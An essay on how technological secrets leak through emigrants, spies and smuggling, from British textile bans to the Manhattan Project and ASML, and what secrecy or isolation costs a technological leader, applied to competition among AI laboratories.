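The delay can be much shorter if the receiving country already has laboratories and firms that can use what the newcomers know. German chemists dominated their field in the early 20th century. In April 1933, the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of civil servants of Jewish descent, including university professors, and extended the order to Austria in 1938. Universities in the two countries dismissed 93 chemists, about one in six, and 26 of them later worked in the United States.

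*German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) found that patenting by American inventors rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' research fields, compared with the fields of other German chemists. A 2013 version of the paper gives the underlying counts for 166 classes of technology.

| Patents by US inventors, per class and year | Before 1933 | After 1933 |
| --- | --- | --- |
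| 60 classes in which émigrés patented | 149 | 287 |
| 106 classes in which only other German chemists patented | 218 | 249 |

The counts leave out the émigrés' own patents, so the increase comes from other people. The 31 percent is smaller than the increase implied by the table because it adjusts for other differences between the fields, such as their age and how much foreigners patented in them.

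The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow. To check this, Moser and colleagues used the fields in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they had no reason to plan for an American career. This method gives an increase of 71 percent. But allowing for each field's earlier trend lowers the estimates and makes many of the yearly figures statistically uncertain, so it is clearer that there was an effect than how large it was.

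The increase came mainly from inventors who were new to the émigrés' fields, rather than from higher output by those already there. Most of the newcomers had never patented in any of the 166 classes. The émigrés' collaborators became especially active after 1940, and people who worked with those collaborators also patented more. The total effect was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s. An employer that considers only what a departing expert knows will therefore underestimate the loss, because the expert may also draw other people into the field and train them.

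New arrivals don't always have this effect. Moser and colleagues cite a study which found that American mathematicians published less after Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States. The two groups may have been competing for a fixed amount of journal space and other resources. Companies and patents are less limited, since a growing industry can make room for more inventors.

Other research cited by Moser and colleagues found that German departments that dismissed scientists suffered large and lasting declines in output, mainly because the people they hired afterward were weaker. When experts emigrate, the leader's own growth rate, *g*, can therefore fall while the follower's *r* and *c* rise, whereas a leaked document leaves the leader's research staff intact.

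### East German spies

A spy can pass on knowledge for years without changing jobs. East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, relied on informants in West German companies, most of them mid-level engineers and scientists. The Stasi often recruited them at universities, then waited while they built careers in the companies it wanted to watch.

*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) examines the surviving records of what these informants sent between 1970 and 1989. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the total at 151,627 pieces of information, covering 16 economic sectors. Glitz and Meyersson used the Stasi's keywords to match each item to a sector, then tested whether East Germany caught up faster in a sector after receiving more information about it.

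They estimate that the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War without the spying. An actual ratio of 40 percent, for instance, would have been about 35 percent.

In their 2017 working paper, Glitz and Meyersson tried to rule out the possibility that the Stasi spied most in sectors where East Germany was going to catch up anyway. One test used only the variation in the flow of information that came from informants already in place in 1970. Another looked at what happened when productive informants stopped reporting. Both gave somewhat larger effects than the main method. The flow of information also had almost no relation to how fast 18 other developed countries caught up with West Germany, as one would expect if only East Germany received it.

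Most of the stolen information did little good. From 1980 the Stasi graded much of it for quality, and only 2.8 percent of the graded items received the top mark. These few items appear to account for most of the gain, though some items with low marks also seem to have helped. If a few secrets are worth far more than the rest, a leader can protect much of its lead without treating everything as secret.

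The spying was most useful in sectors where East German technology was already close to West Germany's, presumably because engineers in those sectors could use the information. An AI laboratory a few months behind would similarly gain more from a stolen method than one that has barely started.

Spying also reduced East Germany's own research. In the working paper's estimates, a one-standard-deviation increase in information from spies on a sector reduced its patenting by about half the East German average. Patents may exaggerate the effect, since an engineer can't properly patent a copied invention. But the Stasi claimed that its espionage had saved 75 million East German marks in research spending. Meyersson, in remarks quoted by OODA Loop, called espionage a way to keep up but not to become a world leader.

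This can be true even though, as Mansfield found, firms and countries that do more research adopt others' technology faster. Research ability makes stolen information more useful, but a country with plenty of stolen information may choose to do less research. In the catch-up model, spying raises *c* and can lower *r*, so a follower that loses its access may be left with weak research of its own, as with distillation. East Germany's spying program ended in 1989, and Glitz and Meyersson raise the possibility that dependence on it contributed to the weak performance of East German industry after reunification.

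The spying had mixed results in electronics, the Stasi's main target. The working paper estimates that West Germany's productivity in computers and electronics rose from 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989, and that it would have reached about 6.6 times without the spying. The historian Kristie Macrakis, who spent more than a decade studying the Stasi's databases, has argued that the program ultimately failed, according to Georgia Tech. In Macrakis's account, it had early successes such as copying the IBM 360, then stalled when East Germany turned to advanced computing and tried to make its own high-capacity memory chip.

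The spying was very cheap relative to its value, though. The American Economic Association puts that value at roughly 10 billion euros a year, while the foreign intelligence service's annual operating budget in the late 1980s was 17.5 million East German marks plus 13.5 million West German marks. The value is uncertain, since the working paper's earlier estimate was 4.6 billion euros, but even that is hundreds of times the budget.

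East Germany spied partly because Western countries restricted exports of advanced technology to the communist bloc, and it relied more heavily on espionage as the restrictions tightened. A leader that blocks legal ways of acquiring its technology gives its rivals more reason to use illegal ones, which bring the leader no revenue.

### What the victims lose

The spying did not measurably slow West German productivity growth, probably because firms in the two countries sold in separate markets. A company that competes directly with the thief can lose much more.

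*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025) covers 164 publicly disclosed cases of economic espionage against American firms, mostly from 1995 to 2024. China benefited in 80 percent of them. Within five years of a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending were each about 40 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. Firms that thieves targeted unsuccessfully showed no such decline, which suggests that the theft caused it. In the catch-up model, a theft can therefore raise the follower's level and reduce the leader's *g*.

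These figures probably overstate the damage from an average theft, because firms are more likely to notice and report a serious loss, and many thefts never become public. The damage was also concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research, where an established technology can stay valuable for years. A leading AI company that replaces its methods every few months might lose less from a single theft.

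The results for whole industries are harder to explain. American exports in the targeted sectors fell by 60 percent over ten years, but Chinese exports in those sectors showed no net gain. Kao and Tadepalli infer that Chinese firms couldn't make full use of what they obtained. Something else may also have been harming these sectors, since Chinese firms would be expected to export more if they had taken the American firms' customers.

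Individual cases differ in whether a theft was established and whether the stolen information was used to do damage. Federal prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and then dropped every charge in January 2022. A technical director at the paint company Valspar downloaded trade secrets before leaving for a job at a competitor's Shanghai office, but police arrested the director before any of the files got there. At Orbit, which makes irrigation equipment, the manager of a Chinese plant gave a local competitor the firm's pricing strategy, which the competitor used to undercut Orbit. Of the three cases, this is the only one in which a competitor is known to have gained anything, and it gained pricing information rather than technology.

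Nobody has shown that the secrets in the TSMC case improved a competitor's chips. An AI developer that accuses a former employee of copying files would face the same problem, because proving the copying would not show that the files improved a rival's model.

### Researchers who change laboratories

Researchers who move between AI laboratories carry ideas both away from the leaders and toward them. Epoch AI notes that some have moved from OpenAI to Mistral, a French company with far less computing power, but that people also move the other way, especially from universities to large companies. Ideas can also spread without anyone changing jobs, because researchers at different laboratories gossip.

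The leading companies have an advantage in hiring because they can pay more. A junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Adjusted for the cost of living, the American salaries are still about twice as high. The great majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and Epoch AI thinks this is partly because of pay. A company that withdrew from trade to protect its secrets would have less money for salaries, and could lose secrets when staff left as a result.

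Nobody has measured how much of the followers' progress comes from people who change jobs. Rivals can also work from public information, or from the knowledge that something is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein structures, within seven months of its release, although its developer had published limited information. Several laboratories produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some using several times less computing power for training. If outsiders can work this fast, preventing staff from changing jobs might delay them by only a few months.

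Epoch AI doubts that all these ways of copying combined could make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power. Even if a follower understood a new method on the day of its release, a new training run would take perhaps three months, and the leader would advance in the meantime. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, so what they learn from others evidently doesn't let them skip the experiments. In the earlier example with ten versions of a method, even a recruit who knew which one worked would cut the average number of tests only from 5.5 to 1.

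### Restricting who is hired and where they go

A company could leak less by hiring fewer people from rival firms or countries, but some of the people it turned away would work for its competitors. Moser and colleagues recount that in the 1930s the American chemical company DuPont rejected Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. As many of the dismissed German chemists found work in Britain as in the United States.

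The catch-up model gives a rough idea of how much a restriction can slow the leader before it stops being worthwhile. Suppose job changes account for a quarter of *c* and a hiring ban stops half of them, lowering *c* by 12.5 percent. If 40 percent of the follower's progress comes from the leader, as in the earlier trade example, the ban helps only if it slows the leader's growth by less than 5 percent. The limit is even lower if rejected applicants go to the follower and raise its *r*. These shares are invented, but the limit would be tight for any measure that blocks only a small part of the total leakage and also keeps out good researchers.

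A non-compete agreement forbids an employee to join a competitor for a set period after leaving. If half of what people know about a laboratory's plans and failed experiments goes out of date every six months, a one-year wait would leave a quarter of it up to date. Skill and judgement last much longer, so the agreement would mostly protect current projects. It would also make the job less attractive, and if every laboratory used such agreements, the leading laboratory would have to wait a year for recruits from rivals.

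American firms that were victims of espionage have mostly not imposed restrictions in response. Kao and Tadepalli found that these firms did not become less likely to patent with inventors in China or elsewhere abroad. The number of Asian scientists at the firms fell by more than the number of other scientists, but the firms' diversity scores did not fall, so the scientists may have chosen to leave. Kao and Tadepalli find the lack of a response puzzling, given how much the firms had lost. One explanation is that a firm bears the full loss when it turns away good recruits but can stop only some of the leaks.

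The US government was more aggressive. Its China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, had produced more than 70 cases by 2021. Some were for grant fraud or undisclosed foreign ties, which prosecutors could charge without direct evidence that any technology had been transferred. Critics said that the program encouraged racial profiling and deterred legitimate research with Chinese colleagues. If such a policy persuaded Chinese AI researchers to leave the United States for China, they would take with them the knowledge it was meant to protect.

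A company can avoid some of these drawbacks by hiring freely but limiting how many people know its most valuable secrets. The East German records suggest that this could work, since so few of the stolen items mattered. But it is hard to decide in advance which secrets are the most valuable. Limiting access also keeps colleagues from helping with the most important problems and can lead them to repeat one another's work, as Soviet computer researchers did.

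## How long states and firms have kept technologies secret

Countries have a harder time than companies limiting who knows a secret, because people throughout an industry have to know how its machines work. Governments have tried to do it by forbidding skilled workers to leave, banning exports of machines and setting up secret laboratories. In the best-documented cases, this gained them a few years or decades at most. But the leader often stayed ahead long after its rivals had learned the secret.

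### Britain's bans on emigration and machine exports

In the 18th century Britain led the world in textile machinery, and other countries, above all France, wanted its machines. Parliament had first banned the export of a machine in 1696, when it passed an act covering the frames used to knit silk stockings. According to the act's preamble, some frames had already gone abroad.

The ban on emigration dates from 1719, when Parliament made it a crime to entice skilled workers abroad after the financier John Law had recruited 200 to 300 people, including wives and apprentices, to work in France. In 1750 Parliament banned exports of certain tools, and between 1774 and 1785 it extended the export ban to the machinery of newer industries such as cotton. Recruiters eventually risked a year in prison and a £500 fine, while exporters of machinery risked a year in prison, a £200 fine and the loss of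 the machines. Artisans who emigrated could lose their nationality and property.

Britain's ban on skilled artisans emigrating was hard to enforce because customs officers had no good way to tell an artisan from a laborer. About 100,000 people left for the United States from the Irish province of Ulster alone between 1783 and 1812. The ban also discouraged artisans from returning. In 1824 a parliamentary committee found that many British artisans stayed abroad because they wrongly believed they would be punished if they came home, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

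Machines were no easier to stop. An informer reported in 1822 that smugglers hid them in packages and sent them to small ports, and fishermen took them across the Channel from there. Exporters also shipped machines in parts that were each legal to export. Hansard records the Earl of Dalhousie telling the House of Lords that one witness claimed to be able to export Edinburgh Castle this way. When officers seized a part, nobody else wanted it, so the owner could buy it back cheaply and export it. Merchants could also insure machinery against discovery, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a short commentary on the bans.

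The laws had some effect. The historian J. R. Harris found that French agents in Britain feared arrest, and that the authorities sometimes caught workers the agents had recruited. But Harris traced about 1,000 British artisans and manufacturers who moved to France between 1710 and 1800. The most important was John Holker, who advised the French government for more than 25 years and illegally brought in workers and machines from Lancashire. By his death in 1786, he had introduced the spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that spun several threads at once, and Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning frame.

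### Samuel Slater and American cotton spinning

Americans knew about Arkwright's machines and wanted them. Some state legislatures offered rewards for the design, according to American Heritage's *1790 Two Hundred Years Ago*. In Pawtucket, Rhode Island, the merchant Moses Brown was trying to spin cotton by water power, but months of work on the machinery had been unsuccessful.

In December 1789 Brown hired Samuel Slater, who had just emigrated illegally from England. The Rhode Island Historical Society notes that Slater had direct experience of the Arkwright machines. According to the National Park Service, he gained it during nearly seven years in a Derbyshire mill, where he rose to overseer of machinery and mill construction. He saw that Brown's machines would not work as they were, but thought they could be modified. A year later the mill was running. It was the first successful water-powered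 cotton-spinning factory in the United States.

Slater had skilled help in Pawtucket, which Harvard Magazine's *Blackstone River Valley sights and activities* (2020) describes as a center for the region's best ironworkers, mechanics and carpenters. The machinist David Wilkinson and the woodworker Sylvanus Brown built new parts to Slater's specifications. The Americans already had the general idea, the money and the craftsmen, so a single emigrant could supply what they lacked.

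Arkwright patented the spinning frame in 1769, so the United States took about 21 years to get a working version. The bans may not explain the delay, because technologies often spread slowly even when nobody hides them. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) estimates that 25 major technologies of the last 200 years took an average of 42 years to reach a country. The sample of 139 countries includes many that were much poorer than the United States, so 21 years may still have been slow for an American industry.

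Slow adoption of British technology abroad is poor evidence that secrecy worked, because some foreign manufacturers had little reason to copy it. Robert Allen, in *Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, argues that the spinning jenny was profitable only in Britain, where wages were exceptionally high relative to the cost of equipment. If so, French and Indian manufacturers would have had little use for it even if Britain had given them the plans. Other economic historians put more weight on demand, because English manufacturers sold more and could keep larger workshops busy.

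Those who got the machines still had much to learn. Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer found in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* that productivity in French cotton mills rose slowly after mechanization because the mills had to work out new ways of organizing production. The French iron industry had similar trouble. One ironmaster who had brought in about 50 British workers told an official inquiry in the 1820s that the French workers used more fuel and wasted more iron than the British. He expected equal skill only from their children, who would grow up with the work.

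The historian David Jeremy concludes in *The Invention and Diffusion of New Technology in the Global Cotton Industry* that cotton technology spread between Britain, France and the United States largely through migrant artisans. Jeremy thinks the greatest barrier to its spread was the secretiveness of the cotton and machine-making industries themselves. If so, the secrets manufacturers kept from one another may have protected Britain's lead more than the customs service did.

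### Why Britain repealed the bans

Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from 1824, after one of its committees called the old laws "unjust and impolitic." But it kept the ban on exporting machines, so artisans could legally move to France and build the same machines that Britain banned from export. Joseph Hume, the MP who led the campaign for repeal, said it would be wiser to send the machines abroad and keep the workers at home.

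Machine makers in Manchester and Hume disagreed about where the knowledge needed to build textile machines lay. The machine makers argued that building one now took several specialized trades, so emigrants could not easily reproduce the industry. If they were right, free emigration was safe. Hume expected new machine tools to make it possible to build the same machines in Paris, in which case the export ban was pointless.

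For the next 18 years, the government's Board of Trade decided which machines could leave the country. It usually approved exports to places that posed no competitive threat, such as Egypt and India, and was much stricter about Europe and the United States. It received 2,098 applications and refused about 10 percent. In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) uses the Board's records to show how the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce.

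In 1826 a member of Parliament described British machine makers that had £20,000 of orders they could not fill, while skilled workers emigrated to build the same machines abroad (Hansard, *Exportation of Machinery*). By the 1830s Belgium had its own machine industry. Its exports rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, although 1838 was a year of unusual speculation.

William Gladstone, the president of the Board of Trade, gave these Belgian figures in August 1843, when he asked the House of Commons to end the ban. In the same speech, recorded in Hansard's *House Of Commons*, he calculated how little the ban achieved. Foreign manufacturers had once paid 50 percent more than British ones for machines, because they depended on smugglers. By 1843 they could buy from foreign makers and paid only 20 to 30 percent more. Gladstone expected them to save 5 to 10 percent if Britain lifted the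 ban, since they would still have to pay for transport and import duty. Machinery made up at most 5 percent of the value of the finished goods, so by his calculation the ban raised foreign manufacturers' costs by between a quarter and a half of 1 percent.

Gladstone also argued that restrictions had encouraged foreigners to make their own machines. British firms expected £300,000 of orders if the government relaxed the rules and less than a tenth of that otherwise, much of it for models that buyers probably meant to use to build their own machines. After Britain relaxed its controls, firms in Zurich reportedly stopped making cotton machinery because they could not compete with Lancashire. In this case, selling the technology seems to have kept a rival industry from growing.

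These claims came from people who wanted repeal, and Earl Stanhope argued that they contradicted each other. He told the Lords that if smugglers already supplied foreigners with all the machines they wanted, repeal could hardly bring many new orders. The claims are compatible if the ban made British machines expensive enough to send buyers to Belgium but left few foreign mills without machines. Stanhope also believed that the government could enforce the ban by making machine makers report their customers. Parliament lifted the ban that month without ever trying this.

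Britain's textile industries did well for decades after their technology had spread. Lars Sandberg's *Lancashire in Decline* dates the collapse of the Lancashire cotton industry to the years after the First World War. But a growing industry can still lose its technical lead, and American inventors were by then adapting British methods and patenting their own improvements in Europe.

Machine-made lace is a clearer example. John Heathcoat patented a lace machine in 1809, and in 1816 three Nottingham lacemakers reputedly smuggled one to Calais. They had a strong reason to go, because French duties of 30 percent or more kept out British lace but did not apply to lace made in Calais. Calais became a serious competitor, but Nottingham remained dominant in both lace and lace machines until the mid-20th century. Calais lacemakers stayed close to the English coast partly to get parts, patterns and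 news of the latest improvements, since new machines still came from Nottingham.

### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project had better conditions for secrecy than British industry, since it was a single wartime project with no customers. Its managers relied on compartmentalization, telling each person only what they needed to know for their own task. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, which draws on the work of several historians, the managers wanted to hide the project from enemies, from allies such as the Soviet Union, and from Congress and the public, and to stop scientists from understanding the project as a whole.

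The Manhattan Project's secrecy measures failed only against the Soviet Union. Leslie Groves, the general in charge, worried a great deal that Congress would discover the huge budget and cut it off. The FBI and army intelligence, which disliked each other, shared the job of catching spies. The project also needed the best physicists it could find, many of whom sympathized with the Soviet Union.

Fewer than one in 1,000 Manhattan Project employees spied for the Soviet Union, but those who did passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. The most important were two physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall. Hall was 19 when he offered to help. Compartmentalization does little to stop spies who need the secrets to do their jobs.

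Two spies separately gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. Having two sources reassured Soviet scientists, who had reason to fear execution if the test failed, that the design was not an American trick.

The leak also weakened a second defense, the attempt by the United States and its allies to corner the world's supply of high-quality uranium ore. Making enriched uranium for a simpler type of bomb from the Soviet Union's poor ore would have been slow and expensive. But that ore was good enough for making plutonium, and Soviet scientists learned from the stolen design how to use plutonium in a bomb.

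The Soviet Union tested its copy of the American bomb on August 29, 1949, four years after the first American test. The historian David Holloway estimates that it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. If so, espionage cut the American lead from six or seven years to four. Holloway adds that the information was useful because Soviet physicists were already very good.

Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that spying saved any time, since Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything they received, but he accepts that it saved them a lot of uncertainty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* calls Holloway's figure an informed guess, but a believable one, because checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. A gain of two years could have been important. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because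 he thought Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the Americans from intervening.

### Technical detail or the general outline

On August 11, 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, a history of the project. Officials thought the public had a right to know about the bomb and that the Soviet Union would soon learn most of what the report contained anyway. They also wanted to make clear what tens of thousands of former employees could and could not discuss. Groves allowed publication because he thought the valuable secrets were the most advanced technical details, which the report left out.

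Critics replied that a general outline would save a rival more time, because it would show which methods were worth trying and how large an effort they needed. Gordin thinks the critics were more right than wrong. Soviet managers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for the thousands of engineers who joined the project.

But the Soviet Union also had the spies' material to fill in what the report omitted, so its success doesn't show how useful the outline was by itself. Brown's workshop in Pawtucket comes closer to a test. Brown knew that water-powered spinning worked and roughly how, but that outline was not enough, and he needed Slater for the details. An outline may be more useful in a project as large as the atomic bomb, where choosing the wrong method could waste years and an enormous amount of money.

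The United States lost its monopoly on nuclear weapons in 1949 but kept its lead. It tested a full-scale hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955.

### Porcelain and chipmaking machines

A craft workshop can limit a secret to a few people. In about 1708, Johann Friedrich Böttger, an alchemist whom the ruler of Saxony held captive, worked out how to make porcelain, which Europeans had imported from China for centuries. Production began in 1710 in a castle at Meissen, where only a few people knew the recipe. By 1719 a factory in Vienna was making porcelain with the help of workers who had left Meissen. The secret had lasted about ten years, though Meissen remained Europe's leading porcelain maker for several decades more.

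Machines that are very hard to build can protect a lead for longer, even when the maker sells them. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on computer chips. It delivered early versions in 2010, and 15 years later no other company was selling such machines. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution* points out that chipmaking equipment has thousands of parts, many of them advanced products from other countries, while a spinning jenny was simple. A rival would have to copy the suppliers' products as well as ASML's own work.

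The Dutch government has not allowed ASML to sell these machines to China. ASML has sold them widely elsewhere and still kept its lead, with help from the ban on sales to one rival. The weak point, as at Meissen, was former employees. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype, which had not yet produced working chips.

### How far the cases apply to AI

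Kokotajlo does not find Britain's failure surprising or very relevant to AI, because whole economies leak much more than single projects. Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1 in 2,000 chance of giving it away in any year. The chance that it gets out within a year is then about 5 percent if 100 people know it, and over 99 percent if 10,000 do.

The Manhattan Project shows that a single large project can also leak badly. AI companies have fewer people to watch, but *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* notes that private firms have nothing like the government's security clearances. Spies in private firms also face lighter penalties, so money is more likely to tempt them.

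The historical record may make secrecy look less effective than it is, because a secret that never gets out leaves no smugglers' trials or foreign factories for historians to study. Suppose half of all secrets escape, and historians hear about 80 percent of those that do but only 20 percent of those that don't. Four-fifths of the known cases would then be failures. There may also be some bias in the other direction, because historians rarely write about secrets that lasted only a week.

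An AI company may also need secrecy for only a few months. If a secret is equally likely to get out at any time and lasts four years on average, it has an 88 percent chance of lasting six months but only an 8 percent chance of lasting ten years. With an average life of one year, closer to what Mansfield found for ordinary industrial products, the chance of lasting six months is 61 percent. But a lead usually depends on several secrets. If there are ten, each with an 88 percent chance of lasting six months, the chance that all ten do is 29 percent, although losing one might reduce the company's lead only slightly.

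In other ways AI is harder to protect. Slater needed a year and a town full of craftsmen to turn his knowledge into a working mill, and the Soviet Union needed four years and a vast industrial effort to build an atomic bomb. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough processors to run it. Modern governments police exports much better than Georgian Britain did, and even foreign firms obey American rules for fear of penalties, but these controls protect chips better than files.

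According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, spying would matter most if AI progress came from a few abstract insights, which are easy to pass on, and less if it came mainly from more computing power.

Secrecy can also outlast its purpose. The historian Alex Wellerstein warns that controls on knowledge do not go away quickly. A British customs official told Parliament in 1824 that the machinery ban did not work, and said so again 17 years later, when the ban was still in force. A company that closes itself off for a few months may similarly find it hard to open up again.

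The table measures how long each secret held, from the first patent, successful test, factory or delivery to the first known copy by a rival.

| What the holder protected | How | How long it held | How it got out | Whether the holder kept its lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British cotton-spinning machines | Bans on emigration and exports, secretive manufacturers | Less than 20 years against France, about 21 against the United States | Emigrants and smuggling | The industry grew until the early 20th century, but American inventors made improvements of their own |
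| Nottingham lace machines | Patent and export ban | About 7 years | Lacemakers reputedly smuggled one to Calais | Yes, until the mid-20th century |
| The American atomic bomb | Compartmentalization and control of uranium ore | 4 years | Spies, helped by an official report | It lost its monopoly but was first with the hydrogen bomb |
| Meissen porcelain | Only a few people knew the recipe | About 10 years | Workers left for Vienna | Yes, for several decades |
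| ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines | Difficulty of manufacture, specialized suppliers and an export ban | About 15 years before the reported prototype | Former employees helped to build a Chinese prototype | Yes, it was still the only seller in 2025 |

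## What isolation costs in growth

Guarding a technology has economic drawbacks even when the secret holds. A country that stops trading to protect its knowledge loses the gains from trade, because it has to make things itself that others make more cheaply. It also picks up fewer foreign ideas. Its own research slows if secrecy keeps scientists from building on one another's work. The customers it turns away also have a reason to build their own industry.

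### Lower income or slower growth

Suppose isolation reduces a country's output by 5 percent once and doesn't affect growth after that. If output grows by 3 percent a year, it returns to its old level in less than two years but stays 5 percent below the path it would otherwise have followed. Suppose instead that isolation lowers annual growth from 3 to 2 percent. Output is then 9 percent below that path after ten years and 39 percent below it after fifty, and the gap keeps widening.

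A leader that loses income keeps the knowledge it already has, so the loss reduces its technological lead only by limiting what it can buy, above all research. If the leader spends a fixed share of its income on research, and its technology advances in proportion to that spending, 5 percent less income means 5 percent slower progress. Economists often assume weaker returns to research, which would make the effect smaller.

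| Cost of isolation | What changes | Does it keep reducing the lead? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost gains from exchange | The leader's income falls once | Only through a smaller research budget |
| Fewer foreign ideas | The leader's growth rate, *g*, falls | Yes, at least for a long transition |
| Secrecy in research | *g* falls | Yes, for as long as researchers can't share their work |
| Rivals' new industries | The follower's own rate of innovation, *r*, rises | Yes, and perhaps even after isolation ends |

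Once the follower has little left to copy, a lower growth rate (*g*) no longer shrinks the lead, unless the follower grows faster through its own efforts.

### The American embargo of 1807–09

Countries rarely cut off nearly all their trade, so economists have few chances to measure what trade is worth. The United States did so in December 1807, when Britain and France were at war and both were seizing American ships. President Thomas Jefferson wanted to protect the ships and to hurt Britain enough to make it change its policy. Congress banned American ships from sailing to foreign ports and foreign ships from loading cargo in the United States. Smuggling was minor until late 1808, when merchants expected the ban to end soon.

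*The Welfare Cost of Autarky* (Irwin, 2005) used monthly prices to estimate the cost of the embargo. (Autarky means complete self-sufficiency.) Planters and farmers could no longer sell their cotton, flour, tobacco and rice abroad, and the prices of these goods at home fell by about 27 percent. Imported goods became scarce, and their prices rose by about a third.

Irwin then valued 1807's trade at embargo prices. That year Americans imported $85 million of goods for their own use and earned $91 million from exports and shipping. At embargo prices, the same imports would have cost $113 million, and the same exports and shipping would have earned only $66 million. The difference between these two amounts, $47 million, is a first estimate of what the country lost.

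That estimate is too high, partly because some imports still arrived and brought in customs revenue. People also adapted by making more of the goods they used to import and buying more of the goods they used to export. After allowing for this, Irwin puts the cost at $33 million, or about 5 percent of gross national product (GNP), with a range of 4.2 to 5.5 percent depending on how well people adapted. The figure is rough because nobody recorded what Americans consumed, and Irwin's 2001 working paper had put the cost at about 8 percent.

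Exports and shipping had brought in about 13 percent of GNP, so the country lost much less than the value of its trade. A farmer who can't export flour can still use the land and labor for something else. The harder it is for people to make that kind of switch, the closer the loss comes to the full value of the trade.

The embargo gave American industry little immediate help. Industrial production fell by 17 percent in 1808, with the entire decline coming from industries that depended on trade, such as shipbuilding and flour milling. Production in young industries that competed with imports, such as cotton and woolen cloth, hardly changed. These figures leave out small workshops, which may have done better, and manufacturers in Philadelphia expanded their output of carpets, glass and chemicals.

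The embargo lost political support before Britain changed its policy. The House of Representatives approved it by 82 votes to 45, but in February 1809 voted 82 to 33 against keeping it. Members from New England, whose merchants had lost the most, had favored it 19 to 15 and now opposed it 28 to 1. The embargo lasted 14 months. In the earlier example of isolation at a small cost, a leader needed about 13 months to get half of the eventual benefit, so a government that loses support this quickly would suffer most of the harm and get little in return.

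### Japan before and after its opening

Japan moved in the other direction. It had kept out almost all foreign trade for more than 200 years until Western powers forced it to open its ports in the late 1850s. Within seven years it had nearly free trade.

In *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, Bernhofen and Brown (2005) asked how much more income Japan would have needed in 1851–53, when it was still closed, to afford what it could have consumed with trade. They took Japan's imports and exports from 1868 to 1875, scaled them down to the size of the earlier economy, and valued them at 1851–53 prices.

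At those prices the imports were worth more than the exports, because Japan sold things it could make cheaply and bought things that had been expensive at home. The difference came to about 0.22 ryo (a gold coin) per person, when national income was somewhere between 2.4 and 4 ryo per person. Bernhofen and Brown conclude that Japan would have gained at most 8 to 9 percent of its income. This is an upper limit because the method assumes Japan could produce more silk and tea for export without its costs rising.

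An earlier study had estimated the gain to be as high as 65 percent, mainly from how much the prices of some important goods had changed. But a large price change adds little to the gain if the country trades only a small amount of the good.

Nearly two-thirds of the gain came from woolen cloth and muskets. Japan had no sheep to supply wool. It had learned to make guns with Portuguese help by the early 1600s, but its weapons technology then did not advance for two centuries. With muskets, isolation had kept out foreign ideas as well as foreign goods, and by the 1850s Japan was far behind the countries demanding entry.

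The estimate leaves out the technology that Japan imported later. Hardly any foreign machinery arrived in the first 15 years of open trade, and the government didn't begin sending delegations abroad and inviting foreign experts until the mid-1870s. For growth in income per person, Bernhofen and Brown use 0.15 percent a year for the last century and a half before the opening and 1.5 percent a year for the late 19th century, after Japan had adopted a great deal of Western technology and invested heavily.

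At the higher rate, faster growth would have taken about six years to match Japan's gains from exchange alone. Foreign technology and the new government's sweeping reforms both contributed to the faster growth. Even if foreign technology accounted for only half of it, its contribution would have matched the gains from exchange in about 12 years.

### A formula for the loss

No modern economy of any size has repeated these experiments, but economists can estimate the loss from what a country buys today. Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that many standard models of trade, despite their different assumptions, lead to one formula for the share of real income that a country would lose by ending all trade:

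loss = 1 − λ^(1/ε).

Here λ is the share of the country's spending that goes to domestic goods. The trade elasticity, ε, measures how readily buyers switch between foreign and domestic goods. If ε is 5, a 1 percent rise in trade costs reduces spending on imports relative to domestic goods by about 5 percent.

In the simplest case, the formula follows from the cost of living. If domestic goods cost 1 and imports cost *p*, the cost of living is (1 + *p*^(−ε))^(−1/ε) and the domestic share of spending is λ = 1/(1 + *p*^(−ε)). The cost of living therefore equals λ^(1/ε), which is less than 1. Without imports it would be 1, so the same wages would buy only λ^(1/ε) times as much as they do with trade.

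In 2000, imports made up 7 percent of US spending, so λ, the domestic share, was 0.93. With a trade elasticity (ε) of 5, the loss of real income from ending all trade is 1 − 0.93^0.2, or 1.4 percent. With ε = 10, it is 0.7 percent. In *The US Gains from Trade*, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2018) repeated the calculation for 2014, when the import share was about 8 percent, and found a loss of 1.7 percent with ε = 5 and 4.1 percent with ε = 2. For Belgium, where imports make up more than 30 percent of spending, they calculated a loss of 7.7 percent.

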